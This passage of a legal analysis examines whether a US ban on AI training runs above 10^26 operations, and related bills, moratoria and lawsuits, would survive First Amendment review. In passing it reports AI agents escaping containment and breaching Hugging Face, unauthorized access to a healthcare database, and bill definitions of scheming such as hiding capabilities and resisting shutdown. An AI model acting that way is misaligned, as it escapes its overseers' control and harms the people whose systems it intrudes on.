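To justify a limit on size, the government would need to show that containment stops working as models grow. It could start with the fact that OpenAI employs capable security engineers and its agents still escaped through weaknesses nobody had noticed. A more capable model should find more of them. If Congress heard convincing testimony that no developer could reliably contain a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total ban would be much easier to defend. No one appears to have shown this yet, and the 10^26 threshold is harder to justify because many frontier models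 fall below it.

The history of federal policy would not help the government defend a ban. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order little more than a year later. The government thus gave up a milder tool that used the same threshold. Massachusetts lost McCullen v. Coakley partly because it had not used its existing laws. A challenger would say that Congress cannot go from no reporting requirement to a criminal prohibition without first trying something in between.

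That argument slightly overstates *McCullen*. The Court wanted evidence that Massachusetts had seriously tried the tools it had or considered methods that worked elsewhere, but it did not say that a state must try every alternative first. Congress could provide such evidence by studying how the European, Californian and New York laws have performed and explaining in its findings why they are not enough. In the TikTok case, the government had similar evidence from years of failed negotiations over a security agreement.

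### How much do the gaps count?

A law that addresses only part of a problem is underinclusive. The challengers in *Paxton* complained that Texas had left out search engines and social media, where children are also likely to find pornography. The U.S. Supreme Court replied, quoting its TikTok decision, that "the First Amendment imposes no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation" under intermediate scrutiny, and that a state does not have to solve a whole problem at once.

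The majority still checked that the gaps in the law's coverage made sense. The Texas law covered only websites where more than a third of the material was obscene for minors, which excluded most social media. The Court found it reasonable to think that sites with a higher proportion of such material were worse for children. Search engines were exempt because they have less control over the sites they link to.

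This helps a government defending the sample ban. The one-third cutoff, like 10^26, is a rough numerical proxy for harm, and some sites below it surely do more damage than some above it. Congress would need only a reasonable basis for thinking that models above the compute threshold are more dangerous on the whole. Distillation, foreign developers and extra computation at the time of use would all count as parts of the problem that Congress had left for later.

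Gaps in the ban's coverage can still weaken the government's case indirectly. If developers can build equally dangerous models below the threshold, stopping the runs above it may not make anyone much safer. The entire burden on expression, not just part of it, would then fail to advance the government's goal. The developer should therefore use its evidence about efficiency to argue that the ban doesn't work, rather than that it covers too little.

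Timing would matter to that argument. In the ban's first year, the government could plausibly say that the most capable models still needed more than 10^26 operations, but it probably could not say so after three years of sixfold gains. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) that a challenger may attack a law by showing that the facts behind it no longer exist. A developer that lost its first challenge to a fixed threshold might therefore do better with another a few years later.

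## What ways of speaking would stay open?

Even a law that fits its purpose can leave people without a good way to say what they want. A developer might argue that the sample ban closes a whole medium, the very large language model, that nothing else can replace. The four conditions in *O'Brien* do not address this problem, but the standard for time, place and manner rules requires a law to leave open ample alternative channels for communication.

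### Harlan's reservation

Justice Harlan joined the majority in *O'Brien* in 1968 but added a short concurrence about rare cases in which a law meets all four conditions and still stops a speaker from reaching "a significant audience with whom he could not otherwise lawfully communicate". He thought the U.S. Supreme Court should remain free to consider the speaker's claim in those cases. O'Brien had no such claim, because he could have criticized the draft in many ways without burning his card.

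No other justice signed the concurrence, and later decisions have left its status unsettled. The Supreme Court's *City Council v. Taxpayers for Vincent* (1984) comes close to adopting the idea. Los Angeles banned signs on public property, and supporters of Roland Vincent, a candidate for the city council, had hung cardboard signs from the crosswires of utility poles. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. It applied *O'Brien*, but it also considered whether the supporters' remaining ways of communicating were adequate, which is not one of the four conditions, and decided that they were. The supporters could still speak and hand out leaflets on the same streets, and the trial judge had found nothing to suggest that signs on public property were a "uniquely valuable or important" way to communicate.

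The TikTok decision is less helpful to a developer. The Supreme Court described intermediate scrutiny without mentioning alternative channels. It acknowledged that the app was a distinctive outlet for more than 170 million Americans, but it upheld the law without asking whether another app would serve them equally well. The justices may have seen no need to ask, since ByteDance could keep TikTok running by selling it.

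A judge could treat the availability of other ways to speak as a separate requirement or as one part of deciding how heavily the ban burdens speech. If the developer proves that nothing can replace a very large model, the ban would fail a separate requirement, however well it fitted its purpose. If the judge considers alternatives only in measuring the burden, strong evidence of danger could still save the ban.

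### Yard signs and live shows

A developer's best precedent on this point is the Supreme Court's *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). In December 1990, Margaret Gilleo put a sign opposing war in the Persian Gulf on her lawn in Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis. The sign disappeared, and someone knocked down its replacement. When she complained, the police told her that the city did not allow such signs. She sued, won a preliminary injunction, and put a sign the size of a sheet of paper in an upstairs window. The city responded to the injunction with a new ordinance that also banned window signs.

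The city argued that residents could still use letters, leaflets, phone calls, newspaper advertisements and bumper stickers. All nine justices ruled for Gilleo, even though they assumed for argument's sake that the ordinance did not discriminate by content. They reasoned that a sign at someone's home shows who holds the opinion, costs very little and reaches the neighbours. The city's lawyer also suggested flags with writing on them, which the ordinance allowed, but the Court answered that an unconventional use of another medium would not make up for losing "a distinct and traditionally important medium".

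In *Schad v. Mount Ephraim* (1981), the Supreme Court considered alternatives outside a town's borders. An adult bookshop in a New Jersey borough had added a live nude dancer. The owners were fined under a zoning code that, as the state courts read it, banned all commercial live entertainment, including plays and concerts. The borough argued that plenty of live entertainment was available nearby.

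The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. The borough had no evidence that live shows caused more parking trouble or rubbish than the restaurants it allowed, or that similar shows were available nearby. The Court also repeated the older principle that a government may not restrict speech in one appropriate place because people can speak somewhere else. Justice Blackmun added that if he lived in Mount Ephraim, he would not expect his right to go to the theatre to depend on what Philadelphia offered, since he would have no vote there.

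Blackmun's point would be a good answer if a government lawyer argued that Americans could use large models trained abroad. The sample ban would allow that, and *Schad* does not entirely rule out the argument, because the Court relied partly on the lack of evidence. But the government would be unwise to make it, because the ban protects Americans less if they can easily get equally large models from other countries.

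### A post about a traffic ticket

In *Packingham v. North Carolina*, the Supreme Court (2017) considered a much newer medium, social networking sites. North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders, about 20,000 people, to use such sites if children could join them. One of them, Lester Packingham, broke the law in 2010 by celebrating on Facebook after a court dismissed his traffic ticket. The state's highest court upheld his conviction, partly because he could still use websites that it thought served a similar purpose, such as the Paula Deen Network, named after a television cook, and the local NBC station's site.

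All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The majority assumed that the law was content-neutral and held that it failed intermediate scrutiny because it burdened far more speech than the state had shown to be necessary. The majority stressed how much people did on social media, from following the news to looking for work, and said the state could pass narrower laws against conduct such as contacting a child. It did not assess the proposed substitutes or treat them as a separate part of the test. Justice Alito and two colleagues agreed that the law was too broad, but he criticized the majority's "undisciplined dicta", meaning remarks about the internet that the case did not require.

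A developer would quote the Packingham majority's call for "extreme caution" before limiting First Amendment protection in a new medium. The comparison is weak because Facebook had 1.79 billion active users at the time, while nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. North Carolina had also shut Packingham out of social media altogether, whereas the sample ban would leave everyone with the AI models they already use. Caution about technology doesn't always favour the challenger, either. In the TikTok case, the justices cited it as a reason to keep their ruling narrow, and then upheld the law.

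### What developers and researchers could still do

Under the sample ban, a developer could publish whatever it liked in its own words. It could also train new models using fewer than 10^26 operations and put its own values into them. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that limit. The developer could adapt existing models too, but whether it could legally fine-tune one that had already passed the limit would depend on how the statute counted operations.

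Harlan's exception fits developers poorly because he was concerned about speakers whom the law cuts off from an audience. A developer could still reach the same customers with a smaller model, though it would lose a better way of addressing them.

Cost also counts against the developer. In *Ladue*, the Court worried that people of modest means might have no practical substitute for a yard sign. In *Vincent*, it mentioned its "special solicitude" for forms of expression that are much cheaper than the alternatives. A training run of 10^26 operations is probably one of the most expensive forms of expression, and a company that can afford it has the money to make its views known in other ways.

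Researchers have a somewhat better complaint. They could still write and teach, describe a forbidden run in full detail, and experiment on smaller models or on existing ones. They could also train a series of smaller models and use scaling laws to predict how a larger one would perform, but they could not do the large run to test the prediction. Under the reasoning in *Alvarez*, the case about recording the police, a right to publish experimental results means little if the state can forbid the experiment.

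That argument would greatly expand the First Amendment's reach. A ban on nuclear tests also keeps physicists from learning things they may not be able to learn otherwise, but few people would call it a restriction on speech. Most universities could not afford a training run of this size anyway, so the ban would mainly affect researchers at large companies, including those who study how large models go wrong. The argument may therefore be better suited to a debate about safety policy than to one about free speech.

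### What users could still read

Users would rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which xAI also cites. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held unsealed mail from abroad that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and sent the addressee a card. If the addressee did not return the card within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the mail. In 1963 it detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, who published and distributed pamphlets.

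Lamont could have received his magazine by returning the card. The Supreme Court still ruled for him, because many people would be afraid to ask the government for something it had condemned. Schoolteachers without tenure, for example, might fear for their jobs. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the case was the first to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive speech. Justice Brennan reasoned in a concurrence that a marketplace of ideas would be barren if it "had only sellers and no buyers".

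The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* draws a broad principle from *Lamont*, that Americans may use the media of their choice even if the government calls them dangerous. Read that way, *Lamont* would help anyone who wanted a larger model. But the Court said it was ruling on a narrow ground, that people had to ask for their mail in writing, and officials had picked out that mail for its politics. The sample ban would not single out anyone's ideas. Brennan thought that even an incidental limit on speech needed a compelling reason. That would help users a great deal if it were still the rule, but three years later, in *O'Brien*, the Court required only an important or substantial interest.

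Users could still ask anything of the models they have now, and they would get new models trained below the compute limit. They would lose only the answers of models that were never trained, and the government would argue that this is not a loss because those models never existed.

A ban on training could burden expression even though the banned models do not exist yet. When the Supreme Court measured the burden that Mount Ephraim's zoning code placed on expression, it counted plays that no one had staged yet. A judge can easily imagine what a town loses without a theatre, but it is much harder to say what people would learn from a model ten times larger than today's. Users would therefore need evidence about what such a model could tell them.

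### Abilities that appear only at scale

The strongest objection to all these alternatives is that some abilities may appear only in very large models. Suppose only a model trained with 10^27 operations could read all the records of a long trial and reliably explain where the witnesses contradicted each other. A journalist who needed that explanation could not get it from a smaller model and might not have time to work it out by hand.

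The government would reply with *Vincent*, in which the Court said that the First Amendment does not guarantee "every conceivable method of communication at all times and in all places". The Court also quoted an older decision about sound trucks, which said that reaching more people more cheaply was not enough to justify protection when other easy means of publicity existed. Even *Ladue* helps the government, because the Court accepted there that cities may regulate the physical characteristics of signs. A limit on training compute resembles a limit on a sign's size, since both leave the medium available in a smaller form.

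This is a good reply if larger models are only better at the same tasks. It is weaker if smaller models lack an ability altogether, because they then differ from small signs, which can carry the same words as large ones. The developer would argue that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are a separate medium, and that Congress has closed it completely. A court would probably resist that description. Any limit on size or volume completely closes off everything above it, so almost every such rule would have to be tested under *Ladue*. *Ladue* also involved a medium that people had long used.

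The evidence about scale creates difficulties for both sides. To justify the threshold, the government would want to show that models above it can do things that smaller ones cannot, but the developer needs to show the same thing to prove that smaller models are no substitute. Both sides could cite Anthropic's warning that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The developer would attack the fit of the ban by showing that models below the threshold are nearly as capable, but the stronger that argument was, the more adequate those models would look as a substitute.

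The government has the easier argument here. It can argue that the abilities it fears, such as breaking into computer networks, are not the ones people need in order to speak or learn, and that models trained below the compute limit already write and translate well. To rebut this, a developer would have to identify a particular expressive use that models below the limit can't support and explain why. A developer that referred only vaguely to future capabilities could have the same trouble Defense Distributed had with its gun files.

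Substitutes would also improve. If training methods keep getting six times more efficient each year, a developer could match the performance of a larger model while staying within the limit after

t = log(C ÷ 10^26) ÷ log 6

years, where C is the number of operations the larger model would take today. For 3 × 10^26 operations, the wait is about seven months. For 10^27 it is about fifteen months, and for 10^28 a little over two and a half years. These figures assume that the average rate holds for the ability in question, which is doubtful if the ability really depends on scale. If it does hold, a fixed limit delays each new ability instead of ruling it out, though users would always be some way behind what developers could otherwise have built.

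### A lower limit, or one without an end

A lower threshold would make the developer's argument much stronger. With a limit of 10^23 operations, the largest permitted run could train, for example, a model with about 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The ban would then stop universities and small companies, which have fewer other ways to reach the public. A community that wanted a model trained from the start on its own language and literature would have to adapt someone else's model if the training took more than 10^23 operations. In *Ladue*, the Court thought it mattered whose house a sign stood in front of, and the community could argue that it matters who trained a model. If Congress set the limit low enough to prevent anyone from training a useful language model, it would be hard to reject the comparison with the sign ban in *Ladue*.

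The length of the ban also matters. The sample ban has no end date and, unlike the TikTok law, gives nobody a way to lift it. If its compute limit stayed fixed, better training methods would soften the ban, because abilities that are out of reach this year might be lawful to build in two years. The government could then tell users that they only had to wait. It could not say this if Congress kept lowering the limit to match better methods, or if the ban defined the forbidden systems by what they can do, as the Sanders-Casar bill does.

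A pause of a year or two would be easier to defend, since developers could train the larger models once it ended. Delay can still destroy the value of speech. Gilleo was protesting a war that was about to begin, and the right to put up her sign two years later would have been almost worthless. But a developer waiting to train a larger model could seldom show that kind of urgency.

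## How would the wording of the ban change the result?

Proposals from lawmakers and advocates differ from the sample ban in ways that matter under *O'Brien*. One bill uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but regulates releasing a model instead of training it. Others describe a dangerous ability or limit the size of a building. A small change in wording can mean that *O'Brien* no longer applies to a law, which sometimes helps the government.

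### Exempting harmless models

The sample ban covers every kind of model, including weather-forecasting models. The obvious way to narrow it is to exempt systems that pose little danger. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies its threshold of 10^25 operations only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

An exemption like that, based on what a model does, would improve the ban's fit by sparing runs unrelated to the danger. But the government could also lose one of its best arguments. Under *Arcara*, the government wants to show that the ban regulates computing in general. If Congress exempted every model that doesn't produce language, the ban would apply almost entirely to models that do, and it would look more like Minnesota's tax on ink.

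An exemption for models that cannot write software or operate a computer would be legally safer. It follows from the fear of cyberattacks and loss of control, and it doesn't separate models that produce language from those that don't.

Exemptions based on subject matter are much riskier. Arkansas once taxed general-interest magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because whether a magazine owed it depended on the magazine's topic. A training ban that exempted chatbots for education or health would have the same defect and would face strict scrutiny. An exemption for "beneficial" models would be worse, since an official might judge a model beneficial because he liked its opinions.

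In medicine, an exemption based on function can be close to one based on subject. A model that marks possible tumours on a scan performs a function, while a chatbot that answers questions about cancer discusses a subject. A drafter who wanted to spare medical research could exempt models that analyse images or predict the shapes of proteins, without using the word "medical".

A developer who proved that an exemption was unconstitutional might still gain nothing. In 1991 Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six justices agreed that favouring debt collectors violated the First Amendment. But seven voted to strike out only the exemption, partly because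 the statute had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if one part is struck out, so the consultants still could not make their calls. If a ban on training had a similar clause, a court could strike out its exemption for educational chatbots and leave the ban in force for everyone.

### Banning what a model can do

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, which had no number at the time, defines the systems it would ban by their abilities. According to a summary from Sanders's office, it would ban systems that match or exceed human cognition "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

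The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

A capability ban would fit the danger better than the sample ban in one respect. It would cover a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, so better training methods would not gradually make the ban useless. It would also allow a harmless model trained with 10^27 operations, which would answer the complaint that Congress had stopped safe models along with dangerous ones.

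A ban defined by dangerous abilities would be harder to defend under O'Brien's requirement that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of such an ability in its September 3 announcement. A system that resists shutdown is dangerous whatever anyone reads or believes, but deception works by changing what someone thinks. An inspector testing for deception would have to question the model and judge how its answers would affect a listener.

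The government could reply that lies have little value, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech. It struck down the law under which Xavier Alvarez had been convicted for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. A ban on the ability to deceive would also be extremely broad, because any capable language model can write a convincing lie, and novelists need that ability too.

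Congress could avoid most of this problem by borrowing a definition from another bill, S. 2938. That bill defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving a system's own designers or operators, including by hiding its capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. The harm of such behavior is that the people responsible for a system can no longer control it, which doesn't depend on the public hearing a false idea. A ban limited to systems capable of scheming would have a good chance of receiving intermediate scrutiny.

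The main definition of superintelligence raises a different problem, vagueness. It is unclear how many tasks make up a broad range or whether a system must match an average person or a leading expert, yet a person could go to prison for up to 20 years under the Sanders-Casar bill. Courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and they worry more about vagueness when it could discourage speech. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down criminal limits on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material online, partly because speakers could not be sure what those words covered.

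The vagueness is worse because a developer can calculate how many operations a run will take before starting it, but cannot fully measure a model's abilities until the model exists. A developer might therefore commit the crime before anyone could know it. Congress could punish only developers who knowingly built a forbidden system, as *Smith v. California*, the case about booksellers, suggests it should. That would be fairer, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid testing their models' abilities thoroughly.

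The definition might cover models that people already use. A developer would argue that today's best systems match human performance on a wide range of tasks. The bill would prohibit deploying a superintelligence as well as developing one, and would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of such systems. Users challenging the sample ban can object only to losing models that don't exist yet. A capability ban that covered current chatbots would take away something many people already rely on, which would make *Packingham*, the social media case, a much stronger precedent for users.

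The bill would pause development of "advanced AI" until the new agency had written its rules, but the sponsors' summary does not define that term. Congress could define it with a compute threshold. The pause would then resemble the sample ban, except that it could end, which would favor the government. If Congress instead paused all "increasingly powerful AI", the phrase Sanders used in the announcement, developers would again have trouble telling what was legal.

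### Testing models above the threshold

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a much milder bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same threshold as the sample ban. It defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The developer of such a system would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. No one could release the system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

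The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it would not prohibit any training run or require a model to pass. A developer could receive a report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. That is a small burden on expression, more like the age checks in *Paxton* than the buffer zones in *McCullen*. The threshold's imprecision also matters less, because a harmless model above the line would only have to go through testing. If a court applied *O'Brien*, the government should win fairly easily.

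A developer might get First Amendment review of this bill more easily than of the sample ban. The bill counts releasing an open-source system as deployment, and posting weights for anyone to download has more in common with publishing than a training run does. Junger and Bernstein, the professors who challenged the encryption rules, also wanted to share code for others to study. But the developer would have much less to complain about under this bill.

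The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests, and the Secretary of Energy could keep asking for material that the programme needed. A developer might fear that releasing a model while a request was outstanding would cost it $1 million a day. If Congress let officials refuse permission to release a model, their discretion would raise a separate issue under the law of prior restraint, though Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval scheme with adequate procedures.

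The Secretary would have less discretion over the threshold. He could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress could then respond to better training methods without letting an official decide alone which developers the law covered.

A developer challenging the sample ban would also cite S. 2938, under *McCullen*, as a milder measure that Congress had considered and not tried. The government would be in a much better position if Congress had passed S. 2938 first. The bill's programme would test models for loss of control and for the ability to help an enemy build weapons. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. If several years of tests showed that models above 10^26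 operations were hard to control, Congress would have the kind of record that courts looked for in *Turner* and *McCullen*.

Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two cosponsors for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

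### Limiting buildings and chips

Congress could also restrict data centres instead of training itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Sanders introduced it on March 25, and it went to the same committee as S. 2938. It will also expire in January unless Congress passes it.

A site would count as an AI data centre if someone used it to develop or operate AI models at scale. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivered at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cooled its hardware directly with liquid.

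Suppose each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. A 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take nearly seven months to perform 10^26 operations. In practice, the power limit is therefore fairly close to the sample ban's threshold, but the bill would not make any training run illegal. A company that already had enough chips could do a run of 10^27 operations in an existing building.

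A challenger would have trouble getting *O'Brien* review. Building a data centre is further from communication than training a model is, and a court could easily apply *Arcara* and ask only whether Congress had a reasonable basis for the moratorium. The part of the definition about power and cooling helps the government because it would also cover servers run by a bank or a weather service. The part about AI models gives a challenger a stronger argument. A law against building new printing plants would surely get First Amendment review, and a developer would argue that the moratorium restricts a newer medium in the same way.

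If a court did apply *O'Brien*, the government could cite several ordinary interests. The bill would end the moratorium only after Congress had passed laws to ensure, among other things, that new data centres did not raise people's electricity bills, worsen climate change or go ahead without the consent of nearby communities. These interests are unrelated to what a chatbot writes, and the government could prove them with utility records, without having to persuade a judge that AI might escape human control.

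Most of the bill's findings quote technology executives and scientists on unemployment, human extinction and the need to slow down. But one finding reproduces part of a 2023 open letter, including the question "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" That is a concern about the content of speech. Because it appears in the text of the bill, a judge would take it more seriously than a remark in a floor debate.

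That sentence probably wouldn't be enough to trigger strict scrutiny. The letter's next questions were about jobs and loss of control, and none of the conditions for ending the moratorium mentions falsehood or propaganda. The government could fairly argue, as it did successfully in the TikTok case, that Congress would have passed the law for its neutral reasons alone. Congress could still make the law legally safer, without giving anything up, by deleting the sentence.

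One of those conditions is that Congress pass a law requiring federal officials to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure they do not threaten people's well-being, their civil rights or "the future of humanity". The moratorium would not create this licensing system, but if Congress enacted it in such broad terms, an official could find a reason to reject almost any chatbot.

The bill is also poorly targeted at the danger from large training runs. Data centres run finished models as well as training new ones, so the moratorium could eventually make existing chatbots slower or more expensive, which the sample ban would not. Companies could also continue to train models in the data centres they already have. A government that defended the moratorium only as protection against AI catastrophe would therefore face objections that it restricts both too much and too little. It would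 do better to rely on concerns about electricity and local consent.

### Adding limits on research

A cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement meant to address this. No government has adopted it. One of its drafters, Aaron Scher, also worked with Mark on *Governing AI R&D*. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

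The draft's cap is one-hundredth of the sample ban's. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section takes about 1.008 × 10^24 operations, which would be just over the cap. About a thousand H100 chips could do that run in a month, so the cap would affect universities and fairly small companies as well as the largest developers. Under *O'Brien*, the government would need evidence that runs of this size were dangerous, and the draft would stop many more harmless runs than the sample ban would.

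An agreement that included China would also help the government in other ways. With working inspections, it would narrow one of the main gaps in the sample ban, which is foreign developers. Courts also defer more to Congress and the President on foreign policy. But a treaty cannot remove First Amendment limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that American civilians living with the armed forces abroad were entitled to a jury trial in capital cases, despite an agreement allowing military trials. The lead opinion said that no agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution.

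A court would have to assess limits on experiments separately from limits on publication. Congress could defend a ban on certain experiments on chips much as it would defend the sample ban. But if it prohibited researchers from publishing a better training method, *O'Brien* would not apply, because the law would restrict the communication of particular information directly, not as a side effect of regulating something else.

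Inspectors can enforce a compute cap without reading anything, but to enforce a ban on publishing, someone has to read the paper and decide whether its subject is forbidden. A publishing ban would therefore be content-based on its face, and the harm it targets would come from what readers learned. It would closely resemble the terrorism statute in *Holder*, under which people broke the law by passing on specialized knowledge.

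The government would find the ban even harder to defend if officials reviewed papers before publication. Mark and Scher describe the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government has to show that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher still favour classification, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which keeps sensitive nuclear research secret.

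The nuclear precedent gives only limited support for restricting papers on AI training. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the injunction. A paper about training efficiency would also be a less immediate threat than a bomb design, since someone would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and lose control of it.

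Each kind of limit would also make the other harder to defend in court. Part of the government's defence of the sample ban is that a developer could still publish a detailed explanation of how to carry out a forbidden run. The draft's limits on research would remove some of that freedom. Congress would therefore be wise to put the cap and the research rules in separate statutes, or at least include a severability clause, so that a court could strike down the bar on publishing and leave the cap in force.

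A cap that survived in court without the research limits could still lose much of its effect fairly quickly. If training continued to become six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations today would fit under the drafters' cap in two years.

### A freeze ordered by a judge

A ban could come from a court rather than a legislature. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. In *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, Nagle (2026) describes the case as an attempt to freeze frontier AI over the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe.

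The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Two months earlier, the Alliance's chief executive had declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban, telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

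Accounts of the order the nonprofits want differ slightly. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a ceiling that would hold capabilities at their current level. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes a bar on more capable systems, and another on letting AI systems direct research into them.

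An order against all new models would burden speech more than a ceiling on capability would, because it would stop even a small chatbot, while the ceiling would allow new models no more powerful than today's. Either order would restrict deployment as well as training, so it would come closer to regulating speech than the sample ban does.

The plaintiffs are private groups, but a court order enforcing state law is government action, so the companies could raise the First Amendment. If a judge found that developing or deploying models was expressive, the closest precedent would be *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994). In September 1992 a state judge ordered anti-abortion protesters not to block access to a clinic in Melbourne, Florida. The protests continued to interfere with access, and six months later the judge issued a broader order that kept protesters 36 feet from the clinic and barred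 them from approaching patients within 300 feet of it unless the patients wanted to talk.

The Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction must fit its purpose more closely than a content-neutral statute. A statute reflects a legislature's choice and applies to everyone. An injunction applies to particular people because a judge has found that they broke the law or were about to, which creates a greater risk of censorship and uneven treatment. The Court therefore asked whether each part of the order would "burden no more speech than necessary" to serve a significant interest. It upheld the 36-foot zone around the entrances and driveway, partly because an earlier order had failed, but struck down the 300-foot rule on approaching patients. Three justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

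The *Madsen* standard omits the word "substantially", which gives the government so much leeway under *Ward*. A company could therefore defeat a freeze by showing that a narrower order would protect the public, such as one requiring OpenAI to isolate its training systems, monitor its agents and let independent experts inspect both. The Florida judge in *Madsen* issued a wider order after a narrow one had failed, but no AI company has yet violated a narrow order of this kind.

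The plaintiffs would also need evidence against each company. The complaint opens with incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the breach at Hugging Face, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents would support some kind of order against those two companies, but would not by themselves justify a freeze at Google, Meta or SpaceX, even if the same technology made similar incidents likely there.

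The judge also would not owe the plaintiffs the deference that Congress gets under *Turner*, because no legislature has decided that California needs a freeze on AI. The plaintiffs would have to prove the danger, largely by quoting the companies' own executives and warnings. For example, the complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that an AI catastrophe might exceed what the insurance industry could cover. Such statements are good evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether anything short of a freeze would work.

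An injunction has some advantages. Both sides can question witnesses before a judge decides, and the judge can tailor the order to what they prove and lift it when a company improves its security. A narrow, temporary order based on a full trial might satisfy *Madsen*. The general freeze that the nonprofits want would be much harder to defend.

Florida has asked for something closer to a narrow order. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the request in the circuit court in Highlands County on September 28, 2026, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He wants to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it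 safe*).

The order would resemble the conditional ban on TikTok because OpenAI could resume development once it had those guardrails. It would also apply to the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face. The part about minors would need its own First Amendment analysis because it would keep people from using a chatbot that already exists.

Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it added safeguards. A judge might see less need for an order while that pause lasts, although the company could end it at any time. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled in the nonprofits' case. Either court could avoid ruling on the First Amendment question by deciding that state law does not allow the order.

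### The six versions compared

| Version | Likely level of review | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Cap with exemptions | Intermediate if the exemptions turn on function or danger; strict if they turn on subject matter | The exemptions may leave a ban that applies mainly to models that produce language |
| Ban on capabilities (Sanders-Casar bill) | Intermediate for abilities such as resisting shutdown; possibly strict for the ability to deceive people | Developers could face prison under a definition they cannot apply with confidence |
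| Testing above a threshold (S. 2938) | Rational basis or intermediate | Officials have no deadline and could delay a release |
| Moratorium on data centres (S. 4214) | Probably rational basis | It restricts all uses of AI but lets existing sites keep training |
| Cap with limits on research (draft international agreement) | Intermediate for the cap; strict scrutiny or prior restraint law for the bar on publishing | The bar on publishing, without which the cap soon weakens |
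| Freeze ordered by a court | The *Madsen* standard, if the First Amendment applies | No court has first tried a narrower order |
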